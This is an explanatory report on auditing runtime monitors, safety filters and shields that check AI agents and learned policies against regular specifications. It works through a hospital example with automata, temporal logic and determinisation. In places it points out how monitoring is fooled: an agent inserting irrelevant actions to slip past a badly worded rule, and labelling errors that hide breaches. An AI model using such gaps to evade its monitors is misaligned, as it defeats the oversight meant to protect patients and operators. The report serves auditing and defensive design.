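# Auditing runtime monitors and learned policies against regular behavioural specifications

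## What monitors, safety filters and regular specifications are

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the events another system produces and reports whether they break a rule. A safety filter also blocks an action that would break the rule before the system can take it. Computer security has relied on both for decades. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider groups firewalls, reference monitors and security kernels as mechanisms that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would violate a policy. Researchers have since applied the same methods to AI agents. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) intercept every tool call that a language-model agent makes and check it against rules drawn from European data-protection law.

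An auditor has to judge a monitor without having built it, and how much they can determine depends on the form of the rule it checks. Some rules can be checked with only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. For those rules, a computer can answer many of the auditor's questions exactly, such as whether two monitors flag the same sequences of events.

### Events, traces and two rules

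A hospital records system might have four kinds of event: reading a confidential record (r), sending a message outside the hospital (s), receiving an approval (a), and anything else (o). The trace is the finite sequence of events so far, so r o s means a read, then some other event, then an outgoing message. The definitions are the same whether ordinary software or an AI agent controls the system.

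Real systems emit database queries, mail headers and button clicks, and a program called the labelling function has to turn these into the letters r, s, a and o. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines the labelling function as a map from each state of a system to the set of basic statements that are true in that state. For the hospital, one letter per event is enough.

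The labelling function alone can determine a verdict. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a teaching case about an agent that may read one folder and email documents. The chat interface logs a confirmation under a user's name and the agent sends an email, but the authorization server, which issues the actual permissions, has none covering that email. Suppose the agent had read the folder first. If the labelling function maps the chat confirmation to a, the trace is r a s. If only the server's permissions count as approvals, the trace is r o s. Kahani and colleagues face the same choice about consent. They let only the application's own opt-in mechanism create a consent event, so a user typing that he already consented yesterday does not create one.

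The hospital has two rules:

- Rule A, as drafted: never send exactly k steps after a read.
- Rule B: never send after a read unless an approval has come since the last read.

A trace $e_1 e_2 \dots e_n$ breaks Rule A if $e_i = r$ and $e_{i+k} = s$ for some position $i$. It breaks Rule B if $e_i = r$ and $e_j = s$ for some positions $i < j$ with no $a$ between them.

The literal meaning of both rules may differ from what the hospital wants. With k = 2, the trace r o s breaks Rule A and r s does not, although in r s the message leaves sooner after the read. Under Rule B, an approval before the read has no effect (a r s is a violation), while one after it covers any number of messages until the next read. The policy in Zhao's case also lets a person approve a batch of documents at once, but it ties each permission to a named recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, which the four letters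 cannot represent.

Neither rule requires confidential information to stay inside the hospital. Schneider explains that whether information flows from a record into a message depends on what the message would have been if the record had been different. That involves executions that never took place, so no test of a single trace can settle it. Mechanisms that claim to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that implies there is no such flow, such as "no message after any read".

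A rule on traces is a regular specification if a finite automaton can decide it. Rules A and B both qualify. "The number of messages never exceeds the number of approvals" does not, because the surplus of approvals can grow without limit and a machine with finitely many states can only count up to a fixed number. The rule becomes regular if the surplus is limited to ten.

### Rule B as a machine with three states

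A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state and a set of marked states, an alphabet of events, and transitions between states that occur as events arrive. In a deterministic automaton, each combination of state and event leads to exactly one next state, so each trace follows a single path, called its run. The automaton accepts the trace if the run ends in a marked state. Authors differ on whether marked states stand for good traces or bad ones. In this report they stand for bad ones, so accepting a trace means flagging it.

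Rule B needs three states: *clear*, *approval needed* and *violated*. The machine starts in *clear*. A read moves it from *clear* to *approval needed*, and the other three events leave it in *clear*. From *approval needed*, an approval returns it to *clear*, a send moves it to *violated*, and another read or an irrelevant event changes nothing. The machine never leaves *violated*, which is the only marked state.

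On the sequence r a s, the machine moves from *clear* to *approval needed*, returns to *clear* when the approval arrives, and stays there when the message is sent. On r o s, it moves from *clear* to *approval needed*, stays there through the irrelevant event, and moves to *violated* when the message is sent. Until the rule is broken, the machine's state records only whether a read still awaits approval.

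Schneider drew a similar, earlier automaton with two states for the policy that a program must not send anything after it has read a file. Rule B adds a transition back to the state where sending is allowed, which Schneider's version lacks.

A monitor reports a verdict after each event. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue for three possible verdicts: "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "undecided" otherwise. A trace whose verdict is "violated" is called a bad prefix. Their example is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation routine. If the program makes that call before anything bad happens, no later event can break the rule, so the monitor can report "satisfied".

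The monitor for Rule B can never report that the rule is satisfied, because any trace that ends in *clear* or *approval needed* could still continue with r s, which would violate the rule. It reports "undecided" after every event until a violation occurs, and then it reports "violated". An auditor will therefore still see "undecided" after a year of faultless operation.

### What auditability means for a monitor

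Most writing on AI audits treats auditability as a property of a whole system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the term for the design features and the technical and organisational processes that make an audit possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during execution and afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from evidence, and auditability is the system property that makes accountability possible.

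For a monitor of a regular specification, auditability can be defined more narrowly. The monitor is auditable if someone other than its builder can establish which traces it flags and why it gave each verdict, and can reproduce each verdict from the recorded trace. Establishing which traces it flags means accounting for traces that nobody has seen yet, so even a complete log is not enough, and the auditor needs the automaton or an equivalent.

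The machine for Rule B does well on all of this. It has twelve transitions, one for each of four events in each of three states, and anyone can read through them in a minute. Every "violated" verdict can be explained by the last read and the send that followed it without an approval, and can be reproduced with pencil and paper. In a larger system, the builder has to provide for these things deliberately. For each violation, Kahani and colleagues' monitor records the rule, the number of the offending event, the kind of data involved and the action taken. They also wrote their rules in three languages and checked that all three versions agree on every event of every trace. One version is meant for auditors, who can run it on a stored trace with standard software.

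A reproduced verdict is only as reliable as the record it is based on. Nian and colleagues point out that compliance is "undecidable" from a log that omits a field the rule depends on, no matter how many other events the log holds. "Undecidable" here means that part of the past is missing, whereas the monitor's "undecided" means that the past is known and the future is open. If the hospital had never logged approvals, nobody could check the monitor's verdict on a read followed by a message, even long after the message was sent.

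Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs automatically, but Zhao observes that it does not specify which logs would prove or refute a particular claim. He proposes fixing four things before anyone looks for a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. A regular specification provides an unusually precise decision rule but does not settle the other three, so an auditor with a flawless automaton still has a problem if the agent under audit wrote the log.

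### Rule A and the automaton that guesses

Rule A's natural automaton is nondeterministic, although the rule looks simpler than Rule B. Some states have several possible next states for the same event, and the automaton accepts if at least one run accepts.

For k = 2, the machine starts in *waiting* and can stay there on any event. On a read, it can also move to *just read*. From there, any event leads to *send forbidden*. A send then leads to *violated*, where the machine remains, while any other event ends the run because there is no next state. Textbooks describe the choice at each read as a guess about whether that read will lead to a violation. The machine either starts counting events from that read or stays in *waiting*.

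On the trace r r o s it has three runs.

| Read followed | States after the start in *waiting* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The first | *just read*, *send forbidden*, no move on o | The run ends |
| The second | *waiting*, *just read*, *send forbidden*, *violated* | The run accepts |
| Neither | *waiting* throughout | The run does not accept |

The automaton flags the trace because one run accepts. This is correct, since the message was sent exactly two steps after the second read. But the verdict alone does not show which read was involved, so someone has to find the accepting run among the others. Explaining why a trace was not flagged takes longer, because the explanation has to show that every run failed. A flagged trace may also have more than one cause. On r r s s, two runs end in *violated*, each because of a different read and a different message.

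A program that followed one arbitrarily chosen run would sometimes flag r r o s and sometimes pass it, so an auditor could not reproduce its verdicts. The usual solution is to follow all the runs at once. Schneider's security automata do this by keeping a set of current states and updating the whole set with each event. This makes the verdict stable, but there is no longer a single readable state that explains it, as there was under Rule B.

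*Determinizing Monitors for HML with Recursion* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2016) treats determinism as a common correctness requirement for monitors, because monitors belong to the part of a system that everyone else has to trust. In the formalism it studies, a nondeterministic monitor can reach both "yes" and "no" on the same trace. Monitoring was not yet widespread enough to provide evidence that nondeterminism would cause problems in practice, so the paper draws on software testing instead. It cites a finding that about 4.56% of test failures in one Google system came from tests that pass or fail unpredictably, and reports that the causes are hard to diagnose and that developers often just rerun the tests. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because many of those tests fluctuate due to timing or hidden dependencies, whereas the guesses in Rule A are written out explicitly.

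Michael Rabin and Dana Scott proved in 1959 that every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent. Rule A therefore has a deterministic automaton too, but the number of states can grow exponentially with k.

### Filters and learned policies

Many systems that now need monitors learned their behaviour. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent chooses actions and its environment responds with a reward and an observation. Over many episodes, the agent arrives at a policy, a rule for choosing actions that usually maximises the expected reward. "Policy" has this sense from here on. Security writers use the same word for the rule that the system must obey, which here is the specification. When the policy is a deep neural network, nobody can tell from its weights whether it respects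 Rule B.

A shield is a safety filter, computed from a model of the environment and a specification, that gives the set of permitted actions in each state. It can provide this set before the agent chooses an action, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. Under Rule B, the agent may read, send or do anything else in the *clear* state. In *approval needed*, the shield blocks sending until an approval arrives from outside.

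The hospital example is an easier case because only the agent's own message can break the rule. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in wind. If it reaches a certain spot beside a building, a gust may carry it into the wall whichever way it steers. To forbid the moves that lead there, the drone's shield has to look ahead using a model. If the model omits something that matters for safety, the guarantee fails.

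Shields are attractive to auditors because they can be examined without inspecting the policy network. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield depends only on the observed inputs and outputs, the abstraction of the environment, and the specification, not on the details of the learning algorithm.

Filters complicate the trace. Suppose the agent reads a record, tries to send it, is blocked by the filter, obtains an approval and sends again. The events that took effect, r a s, obey Rule B, but the events the agent attempted, r s a s, break it. Kahani and colleagues keep both sequences, one for the agent and one for the compliance reviewer. An auditor who runs the automaton on the attempted events will report a breach that the filter prevented.

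### One execution or all of them

Monitoring checks whether a given trace breaks the rule, while verification checks whether any trace the system could produce breaks it. Bauer and colleagues describe the difference in terms of formal languages. A monitor solves the word problem, which is to decide whether one word belongs to the set of valid executions. Model checking, the standard form of verification, solves the inclusion problem, which is to decide whether all the system's words belong to that set. For most logics, the word problem takes far less computation. A monitor for Rule B needs one table lookup per event, and it can work online, while the system runs, or offline, on a saved log.

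Verification needs a model of the system. The checker runs the model and the automaton side by side and searches for a reachable combination of their states in which the automaton is in the *violated* state. If there is none, the model satisfies the rule in every execution. Otherwise, the checker returns a counterexample, a concrete trace that ends in a violation. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish this from falsification, which searches for a counterexample without covering every execution, so failing to find one does not prove that the rule always holds.

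Suppose the hospital's software places approved messages in a queue. Usually the queue empties at once and the trace is r a s. On a busy day, someone opens another record before the message leaves, and the trace becomes r a r s, which violates Rule B. A monitor flags this violation only once it happens, so a log with no violations in March is evidence only about March. A model checker can find the same trace before the software goes into service, if the model includes the queue.

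## Writing a specification that a monitor can decide

Monitors and model checkers both take the written rule as given, so neither can detect that somebody wrote down the wrong one. Writing a rule that a monitor can decide takes five steps:

1. List the events the rule depends on and confirm that the system records them.
2. Define the labelling function that turns raw records into those events.
3. Write the rule as a formula, a regular expression or an automaton.
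4. Classify the rule, to find out which verdicts its monitor can ever give.
5. Run the rule on short traces whose verdicts its owner has agreed in advance.

The letters chosen in the first step limit all the other steps. The letters r, s, a and o are enough for Rules A and B, but a rule about messages to one insurer would need another letter, because s stands for a message to any recipient.

### Rule B in temporal logic

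LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, adds operators about time to the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, give this grammar, in which p is any basic proposition:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid \varphi\vee\varphi \mid \mathsf{X}\varphi \mid \mathsf{X}_w\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{R}\,\varphi$$

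For the hospital, the propositions are the four letters, and each letter is true at the events labelled with it. F ("eventually") and G ("always") abbreviate formulas built from U and R, and $\varphi \to \psi$ abbreviates $\neg\varphi \vee \psi$.

| Operator | True at an event when |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ (next) | there is a next event and φ is true at it |
| $\mathsf{X}_w\varphi$ (weak next) | φ is true at the next event, or there is no next event |
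| $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later event |
| $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ (always) | φ is true now and at every later event |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every event before that |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{R}\,\psi$ (release) | ψ stays true up to and including the first event at which φ is true, or to the end of the trace if φ never is |

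A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first event, so a rule about reads that lacks the G in front applies only if the first event is a read. This convention is easy to forget. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of the mistakes people make with this family of logics, asked its subjects whether a given trace satisfied a given formula, and it suggests that some of them may have thought they could skip the beginning of the trace.

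In future-time form, Rule B is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(r \to (a\,\mathsf{R}\,\neg s)).$$

After every read, the system must not send a message until an approval occurs. In the trace r a s, the approval at the second event ends this obligation, so the message at the third is allowed. In r o s, no approval comes between the read and the message, so the trace breaks the rule at the third event.

The same rule can look backwards from the message. This takes the operator "since": $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ is true when ψ was true at some event up to now and φ has been true at every event after it. With H for "at every event so far", Rule B becomes

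$$\mathsf{H}\,(s \to \neg(\neg a\,\mathsf{S}\,r)),$$

evaluated at the last event of the trace. At every message, it must be false that a read took place and no approval has followed it.

The past-time form is closer to how the hospital would put the rule. Its inner condition, $s \wedge (\neg a\,\mathsf{S}\,r)$, can also be used by itself to count breaches, because it is true at each offending message and so flags both in r s s. The machine for Rule B cannot count breaches because it stays in *violated* after the first one. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that the past-time logic can express exactly the same rules as LTLf and takes exponentially less computation to turn into a deterministic automaton. It also shows that translating between the two logics takes a lot of computation, so an author who wants the faster conversion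 should write the rule in past form from the start.

The two versions of Rule B agree only while each event carries exactly one letter. Suppose the hospital adds a button that approves and sends a message in one step, and the labelling function marks that event with both a and s. If the event follows a read, it violates the future-time formula, because release requires "no message" at the approving event too. It satisfies the past-time formula, because an approval has come by the time of the message. Someone at the hospital has to decide which version is right.

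### When a regular expression or a drawn automaton is better

Some regular specifications have no LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, recall that LTLf matches the star-free regular expressions, which can use complement but not unrestricted repetition. LTLf therefore cannot express that a trace has an even number of events. Suppose the hospital wants every second outgoing message to come directly after an approval. Even if every message so far was approved, whether the next one needs an approval depends on whether the count so far is even or odd, and no LTLf formula can track that. A hand-drawn automaton needs four states: the next message is exempt, the next message needs an approval, the approval has just arrived, and *violated*.

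Regular expressions suit rules that forbid a recognisable pattern. With Σ for any letter, these expressions describe the traces that break the two hospital rules:

- Rule A: $\Sigma^*\, r\, \Sigma^{k-1}\, s\, \Sigma^*$
- Rule B: $\Sigma^*\, r\, (r \mid o)^*\, s\, \Sigma^*$

Both are easier to read than the formulas. They become awkward when an auditor has to combine twenty rules, because ordinary regular expressions have no direct way to write "and" or "not". De Giacomo and Vardi point out that if those operators are added, deciding whether any trace matches an expression can take time beyond any fixed tower of exponentials. Their proposal, LDLf, puts regular expressions inside temporal operators. It can express every regular specification, and checking whether a formula can be satisfied is in the same complexity class as for LTLf.

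A drawn automaton works best when the rule's owner thinks in phases, such as *clear* and *approval needed*, and is willing to check every transition. LTLf is more practical for a long list of separate requirements, since each can stay its own formula and a program can combine them. Whoever keeps the formulas should also record which tool reads them, since existing tools had no common syntax when Favorito (2020) proposed one in *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*.

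### Safety, co-safety and the verdicts a rule can receive

Bauer and colleagues assume in their three-valued semantics that the system never stops, so the choice between "violated", "satisfied" and "undecided" depends only on infinite continuations of the observed trace.

A good prefix is a trace with the verdict "satisfied", the counterpart of a bad prefix. A rule is a safety rule if every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so every violation can be detected after finitely many events. Rule B is a safety rule. A rule is a co-safety rule if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. "An approval eventually arrives" is a co-safety rule, and its monitor can confirm that the rule has been satisfied but never that it has been violated.

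The third truth value exists because either two-valued reading of a rule can mislead. An earlier paper, *Monitoring of real-time properties* by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, describes a weak reading, under which a rule holds as long as the trace has not violated it, and a strong reading, under which it holds only once the trace has fulfilled it. Under the weak reading, "never send" still counts as true one event before somebody sends.

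The four-valued semantics splits "undecided" in two by also asking whether the trace would satisfy the rule if it stopped now. For rules on finite traces, Winkler and colleagues define the values as follows:

- permanently satisfied: the trace satisfies the rule, and so does every continuation;
- currently satisfied: the trace satisfies the rule, but some continuation breaks it;
- currently violated: the trace breaks the rule, but some continuation satisfies it;
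- permanently violated: the trace breaks the rule, and so does every continuation.

A program can compute these values from a deterministic automaton whose marked states represent a broken rule. A marked state is "permanently violated" if only marked states are reachable from it, and "currently violated" otherwise. An unmarked state is "permanently satisfied" if no marked state is reachable from it, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. For Rule B, *clear* and *approval needed* are currently satisfied, and *violated* is permanently violated.

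Seeing all four values requires a slightly odder rule, adapted from a formula that Bauer and colleagues use for another purpose. Under this rule, no message may go out before the first approval, and if anybody reads a record before then, an approval must follow. In LTLf this is $((o \vee r)\,\mathsf{U}\,a) \vee \mathsf{G}\,o$.

| Trace so far | Four-valued verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| o | Currently satisfied | Nothing has happened that needs an approval |
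| o r | Currently violated | A read has taken place, and an approval can still come |
| o r a | Permanently satisfied | The first approval has arrived, and the rule asks for nothing more |
| o r s (instead of o r a) | Permanently violated | A message left before the first approval |

The last row has to be a different trace because a permanent verdict never changes. A single trace can therefore reach one permanent value or the other, but not both, as De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) note in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*. They also write rules about the verdicts of other rules. For instance, the hospital could require somebody to notify the privacy officer once Rule B is permanently violated.

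### Rules that never get a final verdict

The rule $\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{F}a)$ says that every request is eventually answered, where the requests are reads and the answers are approvals. No monitor can give a final verdict on this rule over infinite traces. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a short proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. Any finite trace can be followed by reads forever, which breaks the rule, or by approvals forever, which satisfies it, so the verdict is always "undecided".

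Bauer and colleagues call a trace an ugly prefix if no finite continuation of it can reach a final verdict, and call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Unmonitorable rules are common in practice. When Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a widely used collection of specification patterns, 43 of the monitors consisted of a single state that always reports "undecided".

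| Rule | Class | Three-valued verdicts that occur | Four-valued verdicts that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule B | Safety | Undecided, violated | Currently satisfied, permanently violated |
| An approval eventually arrives | Co-safety | Undecided, satisfied | Currently violated, permanently satisfied |
| The rule about the first approval | Neither | All three | All four |
| Every read is eventually approved | Neither | Undecided only | Currently satisfied, currently violated |

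The rule about the first approval is monitorable although it is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. The three-valued monitor reports "undecided" throughout an endless sequence of irrelevant events, which satisfies the rule, and throughout an endless sequence of reads, which breaks it. Even an endless run of "undecided" therefore doesn't show whether this rule held, whereas with Rule B it would mean that the rule held.

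Authors also use "monitorable" in a weaker sense. Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions, the weakest of which requires only that at least one trace receive a final verdict. A rule can meet that definition even if, on some traces, no final verdict is possible after the second event. If a vendor describes a rule as monitorable, an auditor should ask which definition the vendor used.

Finite-trace semantics gives an answer for a trace that has ended, but a monitor may still never reach a permanent verdict while the trace is running. Winkler and colleagues state that every LTLf formula is monitorable in the four-valued sense, because every trace receives exactly one of the four values. The automaton for "every read is eventually approved" has two states, one with a read pending and one without. On r a r, its verdicts are "currently violated", "currently satisfied" and "currently violated".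 No verdict for this formula is ever permanent, because a later read or approval can always change it.

The auditor has to know whether the log stops because the process stopped. De Giacomo and colleagues work on business processes, where every case is expected to reach one of its foreseen endings. Amjad and colleagues object that in most monitoring only the observation is finite, while the system carries on. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever, with the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light satisfies this rule, but the four-valued verdict depends only on whether the observation ended while the light was on or off. De Giacomo and Vardi had found the same effect in the logic itself, where "always eventually φ" is true on a finite trace exactly when φ is true at the last event.

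The hospital's records system as a whole has no natural end, so for a rule about answering requests, the auditor can split the log into sessions that do, such as a patient's stay or a user's login session. The labelling function then marks the end of each session, and the auditor treats "currently violated" as a breach only at those points. Alternatively, the auditor can add a deadline to the rule. "An approval comes within five events of every read" is a safety rule, because a missed deadline is a bad prefix.

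Requiring the rule to hold at every moment does not solve the problem. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends finite-trace rules to infinite traces with quantifiers such as "every finite prefix satisfies this rule". This quantifier works well for Rule B, but it turns "every read is eventually approved" into a ban on reading, because a prefix that ends with a read cannot contain the later approval. For the same reason, a monitor that raises an alarm at every "currently violated" verdict would flag every read.

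### How a rule goes wrong

A rule can hold only because its condition is never met, which logicians call vacuous truth. Rule B holds on any log without reads, so a record with no violations may only mean that nobody opened a file, or that the labelling function never produced an r. The problem is worse when a rule depends on an assumption about the whole trace. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, by Mascle, Neider and colleagues, discusses rules of the form "if a always holds, then b always holds". If a fails at one event, the whole rule is satisfied whether or not b holds. Suppose the hospital promises that no unapproved message will leave as long as the approval service is always available. A one-second outage permanently satisfies this rule, even if unapproved messages leave afterwards.

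Mascle and colleagues respond with a semantics that distinguishes degrees of violation, so that a slight failure of the assumption excuses only a slight failure of the promise. Under this semantics, all the formulas that Bauer and colleagues had tested become monitorable. A simpler precaution is to run a second monitor for the premise. For Rule B, it can check $\mathsf{F}(r \wedge \mathsf{F}s)$, which holds if a read occurred and a message followed. If the log never satisfies this formula, it contains no test of Rule B.

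Other rules are too strict at the end of a trace. If Rule B used "until" instead of "release", the formula would be $\mathsf{G}(r \to (\neg s\,\mathsf{U}\,a))$, which requires an approval after every read, even if nobody wants to send anything. A doctor who reads a record and finishes work without an approval would violate it. The two "next" operators cause similar trouble, because "not next φ" and "next not φ" differ on finite traces. For k = 2, Rule A should be $\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{X}_w\mathsf{X}_w\neg s)$. With the strong $\mathsf{X}$ in both places, every trace that ends fewer than two events after a read would violate the rule. For the same reason, no finite trace satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{true}$ ("there is always a next event"), although the formula is trivially true on infinite traces.

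Rule A itself is probably a drafting error. It forbids sending exactly k steps after a read, when the hospital is more likely to have meant within k steps. For k = 2, the second version is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(r \to \mathsf{X}_w(\neg s \wedge \mathsf{X}_w\neg s)).$$

With four letters there are 84 traces of one to three events. The "exactly" version of the rule flags four of them: r r s, r s s, r a s and r o s. The "within" version flags those four and seven more, including r s, the most direct leak. An agent could evade either version by taking two irrelevant actions between the read and the send, as in r o o s. Writing "exactly" by mistake can also make the deterministic monitor much larger, because its size can grow exponentially with k, while the monitor for "within" grows only in proportion to k.

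The last step of the procedure is practical because Rule B flags ten of the 84 traces, few enough for its owner to read in a few minutes: `r s`, `r s r`, `r s s`, `r s a`, `r s o`, `r r s`, `s r s`, `a r s`, `o r s` and `r o s`. If `a r s` surprises the owner, because they thought an approval given in advance would count, the wording needs to change before anybody builds a monitor. The owner should also agree on verdicts for some longer traces that the rule ought to allow, such as `r r a s s`, and check that the flagged and allowed traces together use each of the machine's twelve transitions at least once.

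Experts need such tests too. De Giacomo and Vardi give a regular expression as the equivalent of "every request is eventually answered", but it accepts any trace whose last event is not a request, whether or not the requests were answered. The two-event trace r o is enough to show the difference, because the expression accepts it even though the request r is never answered.

The empty trace also belongs in the set. De Giacomo and colleagues allow empty traces, on which "always" formulas are true and "eventually" formulas are false. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* does not count the empty trace as a trace, so two correct tools may disagree before the first event arrives.

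### Testing the labelling function

The monitor never sees what the system did, only the letters that the labelling function produced. If those are wrong, a perfect automaton gives wrong verdicts. Five small labelling errors have these effects under Rule B:

| Labelling error | What happened | What the monitor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bulk export counts as "anything else" | r s | r o | Missed violation |
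| A read through an old interface leaves no record | r s | s | Missed violation |
| A chat message counts as an approval | r o s | r a s | Missed violation |
| Two servers' clocks disagree and swap two events | a r s | r a s | Missed violation |
| An approval by telephone leaves no record | r a s | r s | False alarm |

Staff will complain about the false alarm, so somebody will probably find it. The four missed violations produce no complaints, and checking the automaton more carefully cannot reveal them, because it correctly classifies every trace it receives.

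How much an error matters depends on the rule. Losing an irrelevant event does no harm under Rule B, since o never changes the machine's state. Under Rule A with k = 2, losing an o turns r o s into r s and hides the breach. Rule A therefore also depends on which clicks and queries count as events, a decision that looks purely technical.

The labelling function needs its own tests, which run from raw records to letters. The monitor's tests start from letters, so a failed test shows which program is at fault. The most direct test of the labelling function is to open a dummy record on a copy of the system, send it out by every available route, including email, export and the programming interface, and check that the right letters appear in the right order. The list of routes should come from the people who run the network, because the author of the labelling function will only have tested the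 routes they knew about. Records of an unknown type should cause an error. If they default to o, the monitor will miss actions taken through any new feature that produces them.

Staged actions test only the cases someone thought to stage, so people also have to label a random sample of real records by hand, without seeing the program's labels. Most of that sample should come from the records the program labelled o, where any missed messages would be. If reviewers check 300 of these at random and find no messages, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records labelled o are messages. In a system with a million such records a month, the program could still be missing almost 10,000 messages a month.

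An independent count can narrow the gap. The mail gateway keeps its own log, and the number of messages it records as leaving the organisation should match the number of s events over the same period. The auditor should also run the labelling function twice on the same raw log and compare the results. An ordinary program that gives different letters the second time has a bug, but a language model may do so in normal operation. Reproducing the verdict then requires keeping the letters as well as the raw records.

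## Converting a nondeterministic monitor into a deterministic one, and the cost in size

Once the letters are reliable, the auditor can check the automaton that reads them. Rule B's automaton is already deterministic, but Rule A's can have several runs on one trace, and its verdict depends on all of them. Rabin and Scott proved that every nondeterministic finite automaton has an equivalent deterministic one, and their subset construction builds it. Each state of the new automaton is a set of states that the old one could be in.

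### The subset construction on Rule A

With k = 3, Rule A forbids a send exactly three steps after a read. Its nondeterministic automaton has five states.

| State | Meaning | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| W | *waiting* | Stays in W on any event, and on a read can also move to 1 |
| 1 | The read was the last event | To 2 on any event |
| 2 | The read was the second-last event | To 3 on any event |
| 3 | The read was the third-last event | To V on a send; on any other event the run ends |
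| V | *violated* | Stays in V |

The construction has four steps:

1. Start with the set that contains only the starting state, here {W}.
2. For each event, collect every state that some member of the set can move to. These states form the next set.
3. Repeat step 2 for each new set until no new ones appear.
4. Mark each set that contains a marked state.

From {W}, a read leads to {W, 1} and any other event leads back to {W}. From {W, 1}, a second read leads to {W, 1, 2}, because W can again stay or move to 1, and 1 moves to 2. The following table continues in this way, stopping wherever V appears.

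| Set | After r | After s | After a or o |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W} | {W, 1} | {W} | {W} |
| {W, 1} | {W, 1, 2} | {W, 2} | {W, 2} |
| {W, 2} | {W, 1, 3} | {W, 3} | {W, 3} |
| {W, 3} | {W, 1} | *violated* | {W} |
| {W, 1, 2} | {W, 1, 2, 3} | {W, 2, 3} | {W, 2, 3} |
| {W, 1, 3} | {W, 1, 2} | *violated* | {W, 2} |
| {W, 2, 3} | {W, 1, 3} | *violated* | {W, 3} |
| {W, 1, 2, 3} | {W, 1, 2, 3} | *violated* | {W, 2, 3} |

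The five states have become nine, consisting of eight sets and *violated*. Each set shows which of the last three events were reads. {W, 1, 3}, for example, means that the last and third-last events were reads and the one between them was not. On r o r s, the machine moves from {W} through {W, 1} and {W, 2} to {W, 1, 3}, and the send then takes it to *violated*. The 3 in the last set identifies the read responsible, so an auditor can explain the verdict without searching through runs.

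### Merging equivalent states

A program that follows the four steps literally continues past V. It finds eight more sets, because V can appear with any combination of 1, 2 and 3, and ends with sixteen. The extra sets are useless because the rule is broken in all of them and stays broken.

Two states of a deterministic automaton are equivalent if every continuation of the trace gets the same verdict from both. Minimisation finds and merges them. It starts with two groups, the marked states and the unmarked ones, and splits a group whenever some event takes two of its members into different groups. On the sixteen sets it runs as follows:

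- At the start, the eight sets with V form one group and the eight without V form the other.
- A send separates the unmarked sets that contain 3 from those that do not, which makes three groups.
- An irrelevant event moves 2 to 3, so it separates the sets that contain 2 from those that do not. There are now five groups.
- The same event moves 1 to 2, which separates the sets that contain 1 and makes nine groups.

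No event splits these any further. The eight sets with V are still together, so they merge into the single state *violated*.

Two engineers who start from different automata for Rule A will get the same nine-state machine, except for the names of the states. As Bauer and colleagues point out, any smaller machine must either be nondeterministic or check a different rule.

Shrinking the nondeterministic automaton before the subset construction would be better still, but it is much harder. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues note in *On the Complexity of Determinizing Monitors* that minimising a nondeterministic automaton is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even a good approximation is hard to compute. They still recommend approximate shrinking first, because removing a state can halve the number of possible sets of states.

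### The count for any k

For general k, the nondeterministic automaton has k + 2 states: *waiting*, *violated* and k states that count the steps since a read. The smallest equivalent deterministic automaton has $2^k + 1$ states.

Before a violation, each set contains W and some of the numbers from 1 to k, so it records which of the last k events were reads. There are $2^k$ such sets, and adding *violated* gives at most $2^k + 1$ states.

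Second, all the records occur. We can produce any one of them with a trace of k events that has r in the required places and o everywhere else. This trace contains no sends, so it cannot break the rule.

Third, no two records can share a state. Suppose they differ about the event j places back, where j = 1 is the last event, so that it was a read in one trace and not in the other. Continue both traces with

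$$\underbrace{o\,o\cdots o}_{k-j}\; s.$$

The send comes exactly k steps after the event in question, so it breaks the rule in the first trace but not in the second. For example, when k = 3, adding a send to the traces r o o and o r o gives r o o s, which violates the rule, and o r o s, which does not. A deterministic monitor that was in the same state after r o o and o r o would give the same verdict on both once the send arrived, so it must be in different states after them.

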